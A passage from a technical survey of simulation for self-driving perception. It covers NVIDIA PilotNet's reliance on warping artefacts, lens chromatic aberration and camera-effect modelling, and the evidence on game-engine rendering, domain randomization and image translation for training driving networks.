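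Subtracting a removes any constant bias. A network that drives 30 cm left of centre on both recordings has nₗ = nᵣ = a = 0.3, so both fractions and the score are zero, even though the network drives badly for some other reason. If it drove 70 cm to the left on one recording and 10 cm to the right on the other, a would still be 0.3, but the score would be 40%. A low score therefore rules out one particular fault but does not measure how well the network drives, as Bojarski and colleagues point out.

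Networks that the team had trained on human paths and tuned for simulated distance often scored above 50%. To fix this, the team changed the labels. People marked the edges of the lane on the recordings, and the midpoint between them became the correct path. If the human was 30 cm right of centre, the unwarped image is now labelled "move 30 cm left", and the image warped 30 cm to the left is labelled "carry on". Human drivers wander by about 20 cm around the centre, so the network can no longer work out the exact label from the amount of distortion.

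With lane-centre labels the scores fell below 5%, a larger fall than the statistics alone would suggest. In 2016 the team gave its artificial shifts twice the spread of the drivers' own wandering. If the proportions were similar in 2019, the shift would still account for about 80% of the variance in the new labels, because variance goes with the square of the spread, a ratio of 4 to 1. The distortion would therefore have remained a good cue, but the lane itself had become a better one. The team also chose at random which of three cameras supplied each training image, which should also have helped because the same viewpoint could then come with different distortions.

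Bojarski and colleagues describe the retrained networks' road performance as excellent but give no before-and-after figures. Some of the improvement may have been unrelated to distortion, because a lane centre is also a steadier target than a driver's wandering path. The MAPA scores are better evidence, since they measure the fault directly. Training on lane centres takes more work, because people have to mark and check them, while every recording already includes the driver's path.

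### Road results and later replay simulators

By mid-2020, PilotNet could drive an average of about 500 km on highways between human takeovers, using one camera and no maps, radar or lidar. An early version had managed about 10 km on the Garden State Parkway. The figures exclude places where highways split or merge. On a trip from Holmdel to North Carolina and back, about 1,300 km with some heavy rain and night driving, a human had to take over on the highway once. If takeovers occur at random, that result is compatible with an average of anywhere from about 230 km to tens of thousands of kilometers between takeovers. Bojarski and colleagues do not state how much driving the 500 km figure is based on, and their chart of PilotNet's progress over the years comes from the Resimulator.

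In simulation, PilotNet also appeared to keep closer to the lane centre than human drivers did, with a root-mean-square distance of about 20 cm against their 34 cm. The team could not yet measure this distance on the road. Since 2019, such a figure has been of little use unless the network also has a low MAPA score.

One late change shows the Resimulator working as intended. At the original resolution, distant exit ramps were barely visible, and PilotNet sometimes swerved just before reaching one. The team enlarged the input to 209 by 113 pixels and gave most of the extra detail to the far end of the road. This required 70% more computation, and the simulated distance between failures rose by about half. The engineers then tested the new network in a car, and it also drove past exits without swerving.

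PilotNet was a research system, and NVIDIA did not intend it to drive alone. Cvijetic's *DRIVE Labs* describes an earlier version, still trained on human paths, as one of three networks whose outputs NVIDIA's driving software compared while the car was moving. Of the other two, one detected lane lines and the other detected the edges of the drivable path. The software assigned the result higher confidence when the three agreed. This comparison could catch a fault specific to PilotNet, such as a dependence on warping, but it would help less with glare if all three networks received the same washed-out image.

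Replay simulation continued after PilotNet, with better geometry. In *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025) train networks for openpilot, comma.ai's driver-assistance software. One of their two simulators uses an estimated distance for every pixel instead of assuming flat ground, so a lamp post can shift realistically when the viewpoint changes. Neural reconstruction later went further by modelling whole recorded streets in three dimensions.

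Networks still learned the shortcut after the geometry improved. comma.ai's companion post, also called *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, lists the remaining flaws in the warped images: errors in distance estimates, invented detail where the original camera could not see, and reflections and lights that look wrong from the new position, especially at night. Some of these flaws vary with the size of the shift, and the networks learned to steer by them, as PilotNet had. The company usually kept shifts under 4 metres to limit the flaws. Goff and colleagues also restrict how much information the image-processing part of the network can pass to the part that plans the path, which leaves less room for traces of the warping. With these precautions, networks trained on replayed video went into openpilot for steering and later for speed control, before comma.ai moved to a world model that generates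 new video instead of warping old frames.

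## Chromatic aberration and other camera effects, 2015 to 2026

Recorded video already contains colour fringes, but a synthetic simulator has to add them. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how large the fringes still are when the image reaches the network, and on whether networks respond to them. The size is easy to estimate, but there is less evidence about how networks respond, mainly because researchers have usually tested fringes together with blur.

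### How a lens separates colours

Glass has a slightly higher refractive index for blue light than for red. The focal length f of a thin lens is inversely proportional to n − 1, where n is the index. A small difference Δn between blue and red therefore changes the focal length by the fraction

Δf/f ≈ Δn/(n − 1)

Ordinary crown glass has a refractive index of about 1.52, and the index is about 0.008 higher for blue light than for red, so the focal length of a simple lens differs by about 1.5% between the two colours. A single lens of this glass with a focal length of 16 mm would focus blue light a quarter of a millimetre closer to the lens than red. With a 9 mm aperture and red light in focus, a blue point would spread over about 40 pixels of a typical sensor. Camera lenses are much better than this because their designers combine glasses whose colour errors largely cancel. The simplest such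 combination, the achromatic doublet, joins a converging lens of one glass to a diverging lens of another.

The error that remains takes two forms. In longitudinal chromatic aberration, the colours focus at different distances behind the lens, so one colour channel is blurrier than the others. In lateral chromatic aberration, the lens forms a slightly larger image in one colour than in another. The channels then line up at the centre of the picture and drift apart towards its edges. Jakab, Deegan and colleagues (2024), in *Surround-View Fisheye Optics in Computer Vision and Simulation*, explain that a smaller aperture reduces the longitudinal kind, while the lateral kind is very hard to remove from the fisheye lenses that cars use for parking. They point out red, purple and green tints along a car's outline and a road marking in WoodScape, a public set of fisheye driving images. (The timing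 difference that NVIDIA's team blamed for fringes would separate the colours by half a pixel if one channel lagged by a millisecond while a post crossed the image at 500 pixels per second.)

A simple model of lateral aberration gives each colour channel c its own scale s_c. A point that should appear r pixels from the centre of the image then appears in that channel at

r_c = s_c · r

If green has a scale of 1, the gap between channel c and green is |s_c − 1| · r. A scale difference of 0.1% produces a 0.9-pixel fringe 900 pixels from the centre. Real lenses can deviate from this model, but Jakab and colleagues describe a comparison of two fisheye lenses in which shifting and scaling the red and blue channels was enough, and more complex corrections did no better.

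PilotNet received much smaller images. If the original camera had 32 pixels per degree of view, the 0.9-pixel fringe covered 0.028°. An early version of PilotNet fit 53° into 209 pixels, or 3.9 pixels per degree, so the same fringe would cover only about 0.11 pixels.

At an edge between dark asphalt and white paint, a fringe this narrow changes one colour channel of one pixel by about 11% of the step in brightness. If the step is 200 levels out of 255, the change is about 22 levels, which an ordinary image file records easily. A network could therefore use the tint if it helped to predict the steering, though the calculation does not show whether PilotNet did. A network with full-size input would receive the whole 0.9-pixel fringe.

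The direction of an edge also matters. Scaling one channel moves a straight edge to a parallel position, so the fringe has the same width along its whole length:

w = |s_c − 1| · d

Here d is the distance from the centre of the image to the line on which the edge lies. The lane markings of a straight road all point to the vanishing point, which lies near the centre of the image if the camera faces along the road, so d is close to zero and the markings have almost no lateral fringe. Even if the car points 5° away from the direction of the road, the vanishing point moves by only 160 pixels at 32 pixels per degree, and the fringe is at most 0.16 pixels wide. The side of a parked van near the border of the image has a much wider fringe. Lateral aberration should therefore disturb lane keeping on a straight road less than it disturbs the detection of roadside objects.

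### Locating image patches by their fringes

The clearest evidence that a network can learn from faint colour fringes comes from research outside driving. In *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*, Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015) tried to train an image network without human labels. They cut two square patches from a photograph and trained the network to predict which of eight positions around the first patch the second came from. They expected that the network would have to recognise objects to do this, since it helps to know that a cat's ears are above its eyes.

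They also expected the network to look for shortcuts. A line that runs from one patch into the next reveals their arrangement, so they left a gap of 48 pixels between patches 96 pixels wide and shifted each patch at random by up to 7 pixels. The network still found another shortcut. Some lenses shrink the green channel towards the centre of the image relative to red and blue, so the green and magenta fringes in a patch depend on where the patch was in the image. A network can use these fringes to work out the positions of both patches without recognising what they show.

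Doersch and colleagues noticed the problem when they searched for patches that the network treated as similar. Some of the matches shared only their position in the photograph and their fringes. To test this, they trained a network to predict the coordinates of a single patch. It was not very accurate overall, but on the 10% of images where it did best, its root-mean-square error was 0.255, compared with 0.371 for always guessing the centre. After they removed the green-magenta differences from the images, the error on the best 10% rose to 0.321.

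Colour therefore accounted for a little over half of the network's advantage over guessing. Some of the rest may have come from the content of the patches, since sky is usually at the top. Selecting the best tenth of images also makes the network look better than it was, with or without colour.

The remedy in that test was a projection. Treat each pixel as a list p of its red, green and blue values, and let a = (−1, 2, −1), which points from magenta towards green. The corrected pixel is

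p′ = p − [(a · p)/6] a

For a greenish fringe pixel with values (100, 130, 100), a · p is 60, and the result is (110, 110, 110), a neutral grey. Grey pixels do not change. The projection also removes real colour. Pure green, (0, 255, 0), becomes dark grey, so the method would be a poor choice for a network that has to read traffic lights. The other remedy was to keep one randomly chosen colour channel in each patch and replace the other two with noise.

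Patch training improved object detection with either remedy. After Doersch and colleagues trained the network further to detect objects in a standard set of photographs, it reached an mAP of 45.7 with the projection and 46.3 with the dropped channels, compared with 39.8 for the same design without patch training. They reported no score for patch training with neither remedy, so the shortcut's effect on detection is unknown.

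A driving network receives the whole frame, so it does not need fringes to locate a patch within it. It could still use them to identify the recording car, as in the earlier example of winding roads. It could also use them to detect a viewpoint transform, because warping an image moves the fringe pattern off centre. Fringes cannot fully explain PilotNet's sensitivity to warping, which also appeared on synthetic images that would normally have no fringes.

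### Adding camera effects to synthetic images

If real images contain camera faults and synthetic ones don't, adding the faults to synthetic training images might narrow the appearance gap. Carlson, Skinner and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Camera Effects to Improve Visual Learning from Synthetic Data*, tried this with five effects, applied in the order they arise in a camera: chromatic aberration, blur, exposure, sensor noise and a shift in colour balance. For chromatic aberration, they enlarged or shrank the green channel by up to 0.2% and shifted the three channels slightly relative to one another. They call the scaling longitudinal, although it is usually called lateral. Their model does not blur the colours by different amounts.

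They trained Faster R-CNN, a widely used object detector, on synthetic images and one altered copy of each. The images came from either *Grand Theft Auto* or Virtual KITTI, a computer-generated imitation of the KITTI set of street photographs from Karlsruhe. They then tested how well the detector found cars in 1,480 real KITTI photographs, using average precision with the same overlap rule as mAP@50.

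With 2,975 images from Virtual KITTI, the five effects together raised the score from 54.6 to 61.9. Chromatic aberration alone raised it to 61.1, more than any other single effect, and blur alone raised it to 59.7. With 2,975 game images, the score rose from 46.8 to 51.2 with all five effects, to 48.9 with chromatic aberration alone and to 49.2 with blur alone. Using about 21,000 unaltered images helped less than the five effects together, giving 58.3 for Virtual KITTI and 49.8 for the game.

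This experiment separates simulated chromatic aberration from the other effects on a driving task, and the gain on Virtual KITTI is large. But Carlson and colleagues give no error bars, and it is odd that the five separate gains on Virtual KITTI add up to 22 points when the combination gained only 7. The effects must therefore have helped in much the same way.

They all had an extra copy of every image. Carlson and colleagues trained every detector for ten passes through its data, so doubling the images also doubled the training. The extra training cannot be the whole explanation, because some ordinary alterations, such as random rotation and cropping, lowered the score on the full Virtual KITTI set. A control with unaltered second copies would have shown how much of the 6.5-point gain was due to the fringes.

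Even if the fringes caused the entire gain, there would be two possible explanations. The KITTI photographs may contain fringes that a detector has to learn to tolerate. Or the misaligned channels may have stopped the detector from relying on the unnaturally clean edges of synthetic images, in which case the gain would also appear on photographs without fringes. Carlson and colleagues did not repeat the test with the fringes in the test photographs corrected, which would distinguish between these explanations.

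In the follow-up *Sensor Transfer* (2018), Carlson, Skinner and colleagues learned the strength of each effect from real photographs instead of choosing it by hand. They trained a small network to set each effect, adjusting the networks until the altered game images resembled the real photographs in style, as measured by statistics from the early layers of an image classifier.

The learned scale of the green channel was 0.999 for Cityscapes and 1.001 for KITTI, each 0.1% away from 1, as in the worked example. These values are only weak evidence about the actual lenses, because the procedure matches the general style of the images and does not measure color fringes. The blur setting, learned in the same way, did not converge.

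A detector trained on 10,000 unaltered game images scored 51.0 on KITTI and 30.1 on Cityscapes. The learned effects raised these scores to 52.7 and 35.5. Random effects within the first study's hand-chosen ranges raised the Cityscapes score to 34.9 but lowered the KITTI score to 48.9. In the first study, random effects had raised the KITTI score by 6 points with a different set of images from the same game. Carlson and colleagues suspect that night scenes in the new set caused the drop in the KITTI score, since they had chosen the ranges using daytime images.

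The benefit of random camera effects therefore depends on which images a developer adds them to. The follow-up did not test effects individually, so it does not show what chromatic aberration in particular contributes. The most obvious changes in the altered images were to exposure and colour.

### Which parts of a camera model matter

In a simulator built for testing rather than training, a network should succeed and fail much as it would in reality, even if training on the simulated images brings no benefit. In *Camera simulation for robot simulation*, Elmquist, Serban and Negrut (2022) draw this distinction between their work and an earlier study by Liu and others, which examined how camera parameters affect an object detector's ability to generalise to other datasets. Elmquist and colleagues added or removed whole components of a camera model and measured how well a network's performance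 in simulation matched its performance on real images.

Their first experiment used a one-sixth-scale car that drives between coloured cones in a laboratory. They could reproduce the laboratory in a simulator and pair real images with simulated ones. The second experiment compared images from *Grand Theft Auto V* with Cityscapes, using a network that assigns every pixel to a class such as road or building.

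Lens distortion and colour cast had the largest effects among the camera components. In the laboratory, leaving out lens distortion made cones near the sides of the simulated image too wide, and a detector trained on real images then behaved much less realistically in simulation. The real camera also had an uncorrected colour cast. When the team trained a detector on simulated images without that cast, its score in simulation became a very poor guide to its performance on real images. Adding noise or imitating the sensor's colour mosaic made little difference.

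In the city experiment, matching the game's colour balance to Cityscapes made the game images somewhat better for testing a network trained on Cityscapes. But it made them worse for training. When Elmquist and colleagues trained new networks on the matched images, the gap between the networks' scores in simulation and reality widened.

Restyling the whole image with a learned image-translation model made more difference than any camera component. Elmquist and colleagues conclude that developers should work first on the appearance of the environment and on large effects such as white balance. Their cone simulator still predicted real performance poorly, even with most of the better components. For detectors trained on simulated images, simulated and real performance typically differed by 0.1 to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

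They did not test chromatic aberration. Their closest test was of the colour mosaic, because filling in its missing colours softens edges and makes colours bleed slightly across them. The mosaic had little effect on a detector of brightly coloured cones, and a colour fringe of similar width might have little effect too. The comparison is less informative about small, distant objects, where one pixel is a larger part of the object.

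### Fringes combined with lens blur

More realistic lens models treat both forms of chromatic aberration together with blur. They use the point spread function (PSF), which is the small smudge that a lens makes of a single point of light. If I_c is colour channel c of a perfectly sharp image and h_c is the PSF for that colour, the camera's image is

I′_c = I_c ∗ h_c

The star stands for convolution, which replaces every point of the image with a copy of the smudge and adds up the copies. A wider smudge for blue than for green produces longitudinal aberration, and a smudge shifted slightly to one side produces lateral aberration. The smudge generally changes across the image, so a complete model needs many PSFs for each colour.

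Müller, Braun and Keuper (2023), in *Classification robustness to common optical aberrations*, used this method to build OpticsBench, a test set that adds simulated lens blur to photographs of everyday objects. They built it partly with cheap mass-produced car cameras in mind, but tested image classifiers, not driving networks. They simulated four kinds of lens error at five severities. Two of these, astigmatism and coma, stretch a point into a line or a comet shape. At each severity, they matched the size of the blur to that of a plain disc, which earlier tests had used to imitate poor focus.

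Across 70 networks, accuracy fell sharply. ResNet50, a common classifier, lost almost 65 percentage points under the strongest astigmatism. The networks most robust to disc blur were often not the most robust to lens blur, and the average correlation between the two rankings was only 0.28. A simulator that uses disc blur to imitate a poor lens could therefore lead a developer to choose the wrong network. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that the strongest blur was greater than a real lens would produce across a whole image, but small objects could be blurred that much.

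These results do not isolate chromatic aberration, because the smudges differ in shape and size as well as colour. Müller and colleagues also made a second version with stronger colour separation, by giving red the same smudge as blue and leaving green unchanged. They published scores on both versions for five networks without special training, which can be roughly compared by averaging over the same four kinds of blur. At the middle severity, DenseNet161 classified 28.3% of images correctly in the standard version and 31.4% in the version with stronger colour separation. ResNeXt50 scored 24.8% and 25.7%. In all 25 combinations of network and severity, accuracy was higher with stronger colour separation, by 0.2 to about 3 points.

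If colour separation were a major cause of the losses, increasing it would probably have lowered the scores. The result does not show that fringes help, because merging two channels also changes the amount and shape of the blur.

Training on lens blur recovered much of the loss. At the middle severity, ResNeXt50's accuracy rose from 25% to 54% on the standard version, with disc blur included in the average. It rose from 26% to 44% on the version with stronger colour separation, although the training had not included those particular blur patterns. Accuracy on sharp photographs fell by about 2 points. The blurred images therefore still contained much of the information the network needed, and it had failed partly because it had not been trained on similar images.

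### Windscreens and ray-traced lenses

In a car, light also passes through the windscreen before it reaches the lens. Where its two faces are not quite parallel, the glass acts as a weak prism. If the faces met at an angle of 0.1°, light that struck the glass head-on would turn by (n − 1) × 0.1°, or about 0.05°. At 32 pixels per degree, that would shift the image by 1.7 pixels. Blue and red would separate by only Δn × 0.1°, or about 0.03 pixels. A steeply sloping windscreen might double or triple the separation, but that would still be much less than the 0.9-pixel lens fringe in the earlier example. Blur and displacement are therefore likely to matter more than colour separation in most windscreens.

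A windscreen's effect on a network is harder to measure. Wolf and others showed that two common measures, sharpness and refractive power, are not enough to judge a windscreen for use with AI, according to the fisheye survey by Jakab and colleagues.

A General Motors team simulated the windscreen and lens together in *On the Relation between Optical Aperture and Automotive Object Detection* (Bar-Shalom, Philipp and Kishon, 2025). They wanted to know whether an aperture of an unusual shape, like the slit pupils of some animals, would help a detector. They traced red, green and blue light separately through the system for 19 distances from 10 to 100 metres. They then applied the resulting PSFs to about 41,000 synthetic images of traffic lights and signs, using the known distance of every pixel. The altered images had coloured fringes along edges, and the windscreen shifted points slightly.

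The team compared a round aperture, a plus-shaped one and two slits, each with four levels of sensor noise. They trained a separate detector for each combination on each of five splits of the data into training and test images, 80 detectors in all. Detection scores varied no more between apertures than among the five splits. The plus-shaped aperture produced a sharper image than the round one at every position they examined, but it did not clearly improve detection. Only the highest noise level lowered the scores.

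Every version included both the windscreen and some colour fringing, so the experiment cannot show how much either one harms detection. Bar-Shalom and colleagues also trained and tested each detector on images from the same aperture, so it could adapt to that aperture's faults. A detector moved to a car with a different lens cannot adapt in this way. Testing detectors on a lens they were not trained on would tell us more about how well networks transfer between simulation and reality.

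In related work, Jakab, Barthel and colleagues (*SOLAS*, 2025) applied a ray-traced lens to images from driving simulators. They modelled an achromatic doublet with KrakenOS, an open-source program that follows light rays through lenses, and calculated the doublet's PSFs for red, green and blue at up to 2° from the axis. The PSFs were close to those from a standard commercial program, with a root-mean-square error of about 0.02 for most combinations of colour and angle.

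They then applied the PSFs to two synthetic fisheye images, one from each of two driving datasets. To measure sharpness, they found the finest pattern that kept half its contrast. This limit fell by 0.086 cycles per pixel, from about 0.2, near the edge of the image but did not change in the centre. A uniform blur filter could not reproduce this difference between edge and centre.

The team saw no chromatic aberration in the altered images, which is not very surprising because a doublet is designed to reduce it and they modelled only a narrow cone of light around the axis. They also note that the result is unrealistic, because they applied the faults of a narrow-angle lens to images that already had fisheye distortion. They demonstrated a method for adding lens faults to simulated images, but did not test whether any network responds differently to the altered images.

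### Whether real fringes do harm

Training on synthetic fringes can improve a detector's performance on real photographs even if the fringes in those photographs do it no harm, so Carlson and colleagues' first study can be misread as evidence that real fringes are harmful. In their fisheye survey, Jakab and colleagues warn against assuming that lens faults always lower performance. Most of the experiments they reviewed on chromatic aberration and object detection reported losses, but the lenses also had astigmatism, so either fault could have caused the losses. In 2024 they knew of no study that directly tested how the lateral aberration of a fisheye lens affects a vision network.

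Jakab and colleagues also describe a 2019 study by Chang and others in which simulated chromatic aberration improved both distance estimation and 3D object detection, compared with perfectly sharp images. They suggest that the aberration provided information about distance. Red may be sharp and blue slightly blurred at one distance, and the reverse may be true at another, so a network could estimate distance by comparing the color channels.

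This benefit may be small for a camera that looks far down the road. Müller and colleagues point out that, for a typical car lens, everything beyond a few metres has practically the same blur as an object at infinity. The relative sharpness of the colours would then barely differ between cars 20 and 60 metres away. Lateral aberration would not help either, because it depends on an object's position in the image and hardly at all on its distance.

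Other camera faults have produced similarly mixed results. Jakab and colleagues describe an experiment in which darkening the corners of street images, as many wide lenses do, raised a car detector's precision from 83.1% to 89.0%. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, so it can rise even if the detector misses more cars. They also mention an attack that fooled an image classifier with deliberately chosen patterns of darkening. Mild, regular darkening can therefore have the opposite effect to darkening that an attacker has optimised.

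*Towards Blind Lens Aberration Correction via Large LensLib Pre-training* (2025) describes software that repairs lens faults in photographs. It leaves chromatic aberration out of its classification of lenses because the aberration had little effect on the quality of the repaired images in preliminary experiments. The repair model also removed strong purple fringes. This suggests that fringes usually destroy little of the information in an image, which fits the small differences between the two versions of OpticsBench. But a network could still easily detect such a fringe, learn to associate it with a particular camera or road, and depend on it, even if the fringe destroys no other information in the image.

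## Training and testing on game-engine images, 2016 to 2026

A simulator must calculate how much light reaches the lens from every direction before it can add lens faults. Doing this accurately takes a lot of computing, so the game engines behind most driving simulators approximate it, and their images look different from real ones. Researchers have tried to reduce this difference by rendering more realistically, by varying training images so much that errors in any one of them matter less, and by using learned models to restyle finished images. For training, there is currently better evidence for variety than for the other two approaches, as long as the scenes remain plausible, but very little of that evidence comes from cars on real roads.

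### What a renderer has to calculate

The light that a point on the road sends towards the camera is the light it emits plus the light it reflects. The reflected part depends on how much light arrives from each direction and how much of it the surface sends on towards the camera. The rendering equation puts this into symbols:

Lₒ(x, ωₒ) = Lₑ(x, ωₒ) + ∫ f(x, ωᵢ, ωₒ) Lᵢ(x, ωᵢ) cos θᵢ dωᵢ

Here x is the point, ωₒ is the direction towards the camera and ωᵢ is a direction from which light arrives. Lₒ, Lₑ and Lᵢ are the outgoing, emitted and incoming light, and f is the reflectance of the material. The factor cos θᵢ is there because light arriving at a slant spreads over more of the surface. The integral adds up the reflected light from all directions above the surface.

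The rendering equation is hard to solve because the light arriving at one point is the light leaving another, so the unknown appears on both sides. A program that tried 100 directions at every point and followed three bounces would need a million rays for each pixel. Renderers that simulate the physics usually average the light from random paths instead, but halving the noise takes four times as many paths. At 1,000 paths per pixel and four segments per path, a high-definition video at 30 frames per second needs about 250 billion ray segments per second.

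The sun fills only about one part in 90,000 of the sky, so random rays almost always miss it, and renderers aim some rays at it to compensate. This works well for sunlight that falls directly on asphalt, but much less well for sunlight that a chrome bumper reflects onto the road.

Rendering also requires the reflectance f, which depends on two directions, each with two angles. Measuring it in steps of 2° would mean covering 8,100 incoming and 8,100 outgoing directions, or more than 65 million combinations, for one patch of dry asphalt. Symmetry and interpolation reduce the work, but the same patch reflects differently when it is wet or worn. Game engines mostly use simple formulas with a few settings, such as colour, roughness and shininess, and developers often leave some of these blank. Pasios and Nikolaidis point out that Unreal Engine 4, which CARLA uses, requires only a base colour,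 and that many objects in CARLA's older towns have little more than that.

Game engines also approximate colour, usually by describing lights and surfaces with three numbers, for red, green and blue. Suppose a paint reflects all the light in one half of the red band and none in the other, so the engine gives it a red reflectance of 0.5. Under a lamp that emits only in the reflecting half, the real paint would be twice as bright in red as the engine predicts. Avoiding such errors might require using 30 narrow bands instead of three and measuring every lamp, surface and camera filter in each band.

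Even a perfect solution of the equation would describe only the objects that someone had modelled, and a real street contains thousands of different things, most of them slightly dirty, faded or dented. Richter, Abu AlHaija and Koltun (2021) write in *Enhancing Photorealism Enhancement* that simulating the physics needs accurate models of objects, materials and lighting, takes a lot of computing, and may not run at interactive speed. Training images can take minutes each to render. A closed-loop test can also run slower than real time, but it then covers fewer kilometres in the same time.

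### Car detectors trained in *Grand Theft Auto V*

Researchers could use the game's large city, which a commercial studio had already modelled. *Driving in the Matrix* (Johnson-Roberson, Barto and colleagues, 2016) used the game to train car detectors without human labelling. The software saved up to five views of each moment in different weather, then used the game's internal records of object class and distance to draw a tight box around every car.

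"Driving in the Matrix" trained the detector Faster R-CNN on game-engine images and tested it on 7,481 real KITTI photographs, counting a box as correct if it overlapped the true box by at least 70%. On KITTI's hard setting, which includes small and partly hidden cars, the detector scored 29.0 when trained on 10,000 game images. The score rose to 39.3 with 50,000 images and 42.1 with 200,000. A detector trained on 2,975 real photographs from Cityscapes scored 35.7.

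The detector trained on many automatically labelled game images therefore did better than the one trained on a small set of real photographs from other German cities. But each game image improved the detector less than a real one did, which Johnson-Roberson and colleagues attribute to the game's narrower range of lighting, colour and texture. They also drew their Cityscapes boxes from coarse outlines of the cars, but carefully tightened the game's boxes. Because a detection counted as correct only if it overlapped the true box by at least 70%, training on loose boxes could lower a detector's score by many points.

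Researchers could not redesign the game's streets, so they needed a simulator they could control. *CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017) introduced an open-source simulator with its own towns and vehicles and a choice of sensors and weather. The paper used it to compare a conventional system of separate modules with networks trained by imitation and by trial and error. An early version had two towns in different visual styles, and *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning* (2017) used one for training and the other for testing. This test can reveal whether a network has memorised its training town, but not whether it relies on peculiarities of the renderer, because both towns use the same one.

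### NVIDIA's two domain gaps

Some of the drop in accuracy between simulated and real images would occur between any two sets of images. *Bridging the Reality Gap* (State, 2018), a set of NVIDIA slides, gives two examples. A detector trained on NVIDIA's own photographs scored an mAP of 89.5 on photographs from the same collection and 74.0 on KITTI. In a separate test, a detector trained on KITTI scored 92 on KITTI and 73 on synthetic images.

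The drops of 15.5 and 19 points are close enough to suggest that synthetic images behave much like another foreign dataset. If so, much of the 19-point drop might come from differences in streets, cameras and labelling habits, which better rendering would not remove.

However, the two tests are not strictly comparable, because the first used an internal NVIDIA network, the second used Faster R-CNN, and their training and test images differed. State also gives no score for a detector trained on the synthetic images, so it is unclear how far the KITTI detector fell short of what was possible. The gap would be 25 points if such a detector scored 98 on those images, but only 7 if the images were hard and it scored 80. The second test also measured transfer from real to synthetic images, while a developer who trains in simulation needs to know about transfer from synthetic to real.

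*Structured Domain Randomization* (Prakash, Boochoon and colleagues, 2018), by an NVIDIA team that included State, supports State's general point more strongly than the figures in the slides do. The team tested Faster R-CNN on the same 1,500 KITTI photographs after training it on different datasets. On the hard setting it scored 88.8 after training on 6,000 other KITTI photographs, but only 45.6 after training on 70,000 real photographs from BDD100K, a collection of American driving images. Training on 25,000 of the team's own synthetic images gave 52.5, which was better than the BDD100K result. The 88.8 may be too high, because KITTI's photographs come from continuous drives and a random split can put nearly identical views in both the training and test sets. Even so, the gap between the two real datasets was very large.

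### More realistic rendering

The best argument for realism is that developers rarely know which details a network uses, and a faithful image gets all of them right, including the ones nobody thought to check. Realism is also hard to replace in testing. A developer who wants to know how a car will behave at sunset needs images that reproduce a sunset accurately, rather than many unrealistic variations.

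Pasios and Nikolaidis provide a rough test of how much networks gain from better scenery. They trained networks to label every pixel, using images from either CARLA's older Town01 or its newer Town10HD, which has much better models and textures. They scored each class by overlap, as for detection boxes, and averaged the scores over classes on a scale from 0 to 100. On real Cityscapes photographs, the network trained on Town01 scored 14.7 and the one trained on Town10HD scored 16.5. A network trained on Cityscapes scored 51.5.

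The better scenery therefore narrowed the gap of more than 35 points by less than two. It did not help in the opposite direction, where the network trained on Cityscapes scored 28.2 on the newer town and 34.7 on the older one. The towns also differ in layout, so this is not a clean test of scenery. A clean test would render one town twice, with simple and then detailed materials.

### Domain randomization

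Domain randomization varies the simulated images widely instead of making them realistic. The best argument for it is that if the colour and grain of the road change at random from image to image, they no longer predict anything, so relying on them as a shortcut doesn't help the network in training. Real asphalt should then cause no more trouble than any other surface. Developers don't need to know what real asphalt looks like, as long as they cover a wide enough range.

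In *Training Deep Networks with Synthetic Data* (2018), Tremblay, Prakash and colleagues trained a car detector on synthetic images with deliberately unrealistic textures, lighting and object positions. After further training on real photographs, it did better than a detector trained on real photographs alone.

Scattering objects at random also destroys useful context. A distant car may cover only a few pixels, and its position on a road is part of what identifies it. Prakash and colleagues therefore kept the layout of the street and randomized within it. Their program picks one of about 20 street types (t), then global settings such as the height of the sun and the camera angle (g). It next lays out strips of road, pavement and verge (c), with random asphalt darkness, cracks, potholes and oil stains, and finally puts suitable objects (o) on each strip. The probability of a scene is the product

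p(t) · p(g|t) · ∏ p(cᵢ|g) · ∏ p(oⱼ|cᵢ)

Plain randomization places objects without regard to the strip of ground beneath them, so a car is as likely to float in the air as to stand in a lane.

The scores below are for detecting cars in about 7,500 real KITTI photographs, with the 70% overlap rule.

| Training images | Number | Easy | Moderate | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual KITTI | 21,000 | 70.3 | 53.6 | 39.9 |
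| *Grand Theft Auto V* | 200,000 | 68.0 | 52.6 | 42.1 |
| Plain randomization | 25,000 | 56.7 | 38.8 | 24.0 |
| Structured randomization | 25,000 | 77.3 | 65.6 | 52.2 |

Structured randomization beat Virtual KITTI by 12 points on the hard setting, although Virtual KITTI copies streets from KITTI itself. On the smaller test set of 1,500 photographs, structured randomization reached 43.7 with only 1,000 training images and stopped improving at around 10,000.

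The lead over the game images is less certain. All three game scores are identical to those reported by Johnson-Roberson and colleagues, even though the two teams built their detectors on different image networks. If Prakash and colleagues took the scores from the earlier paper, some of the ten-point lead may be due to their newer network.

Plain randomization did worst, well below both realistic datasets, so variety alone was not enough. The structured images were also fairly realistic, with proper car paint, grass and concrete. The experiment therefore suggests that varied, moderately realistic images work better than more realistic images of a fixed set of places.

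In *ROADS*, Pouyanfar, Saleem and colleagues tested randomization on driving networks at a Volkswagen laboratory in California. People drove a simulated car along a road scattered with cubes, spheres and cylinders while the software varied the ground, road texture, light, shadows and obstacles. The team then tested each network for 20 minutes in more realistic simulated worlds with cars and trees. A network trained without randomization hit 16 objects and left the road 11 times. One trained with only the road texture randomized left the road once but hit 20 objects. One trained with everything randomized hit 5 objects and never left the road.

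The fall from 11 departures to one is more convincing than the rise from 16 collisions to 20, which could easily be chance. The departures fell as the argument about shortcuts would lead us to expect, because a network that cannot rely on one particular road surface has to use the shape of the road. But the training world and at least one test world came from the same simulated lake track, which made the transfer easier. Nobody drove a real car with this network, and on real photographs the team only checked whether the predicted path looked right. The share that did rose from 12% to 73% on KITTI and from 19% to 58% in a car park.

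### Image translation

Image translation learns from photographs how synthetic images differ from real ones, so nobody has to list the differences. A generator network restyles the synthetic images while a discriminator network learns to tell the results from real photographs, and training rewards the generator when the discriminator classifies its images as real. Since there are usually no photographs of the simulated streets, many methods also require cycle consistency, which means that an image translated into the other style and back should match the original.

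*Learning to Drive from Simulation without Real World Labels*, by Bewley, Rigley and colleagues, describes how Wayve, a British self-driving company, used image translation in 2018 to move a driving network from a cartoon-like simulator to a real car. One encoder compressed simulated images and another compressed real ones into the same kind of internal code. Decoders turned the code back into either kind of image, and a controller turned it into a steering command. The controller learned from about 60,000 simulated frames with steering labels. The roughly 58,000 real frames had no labels.

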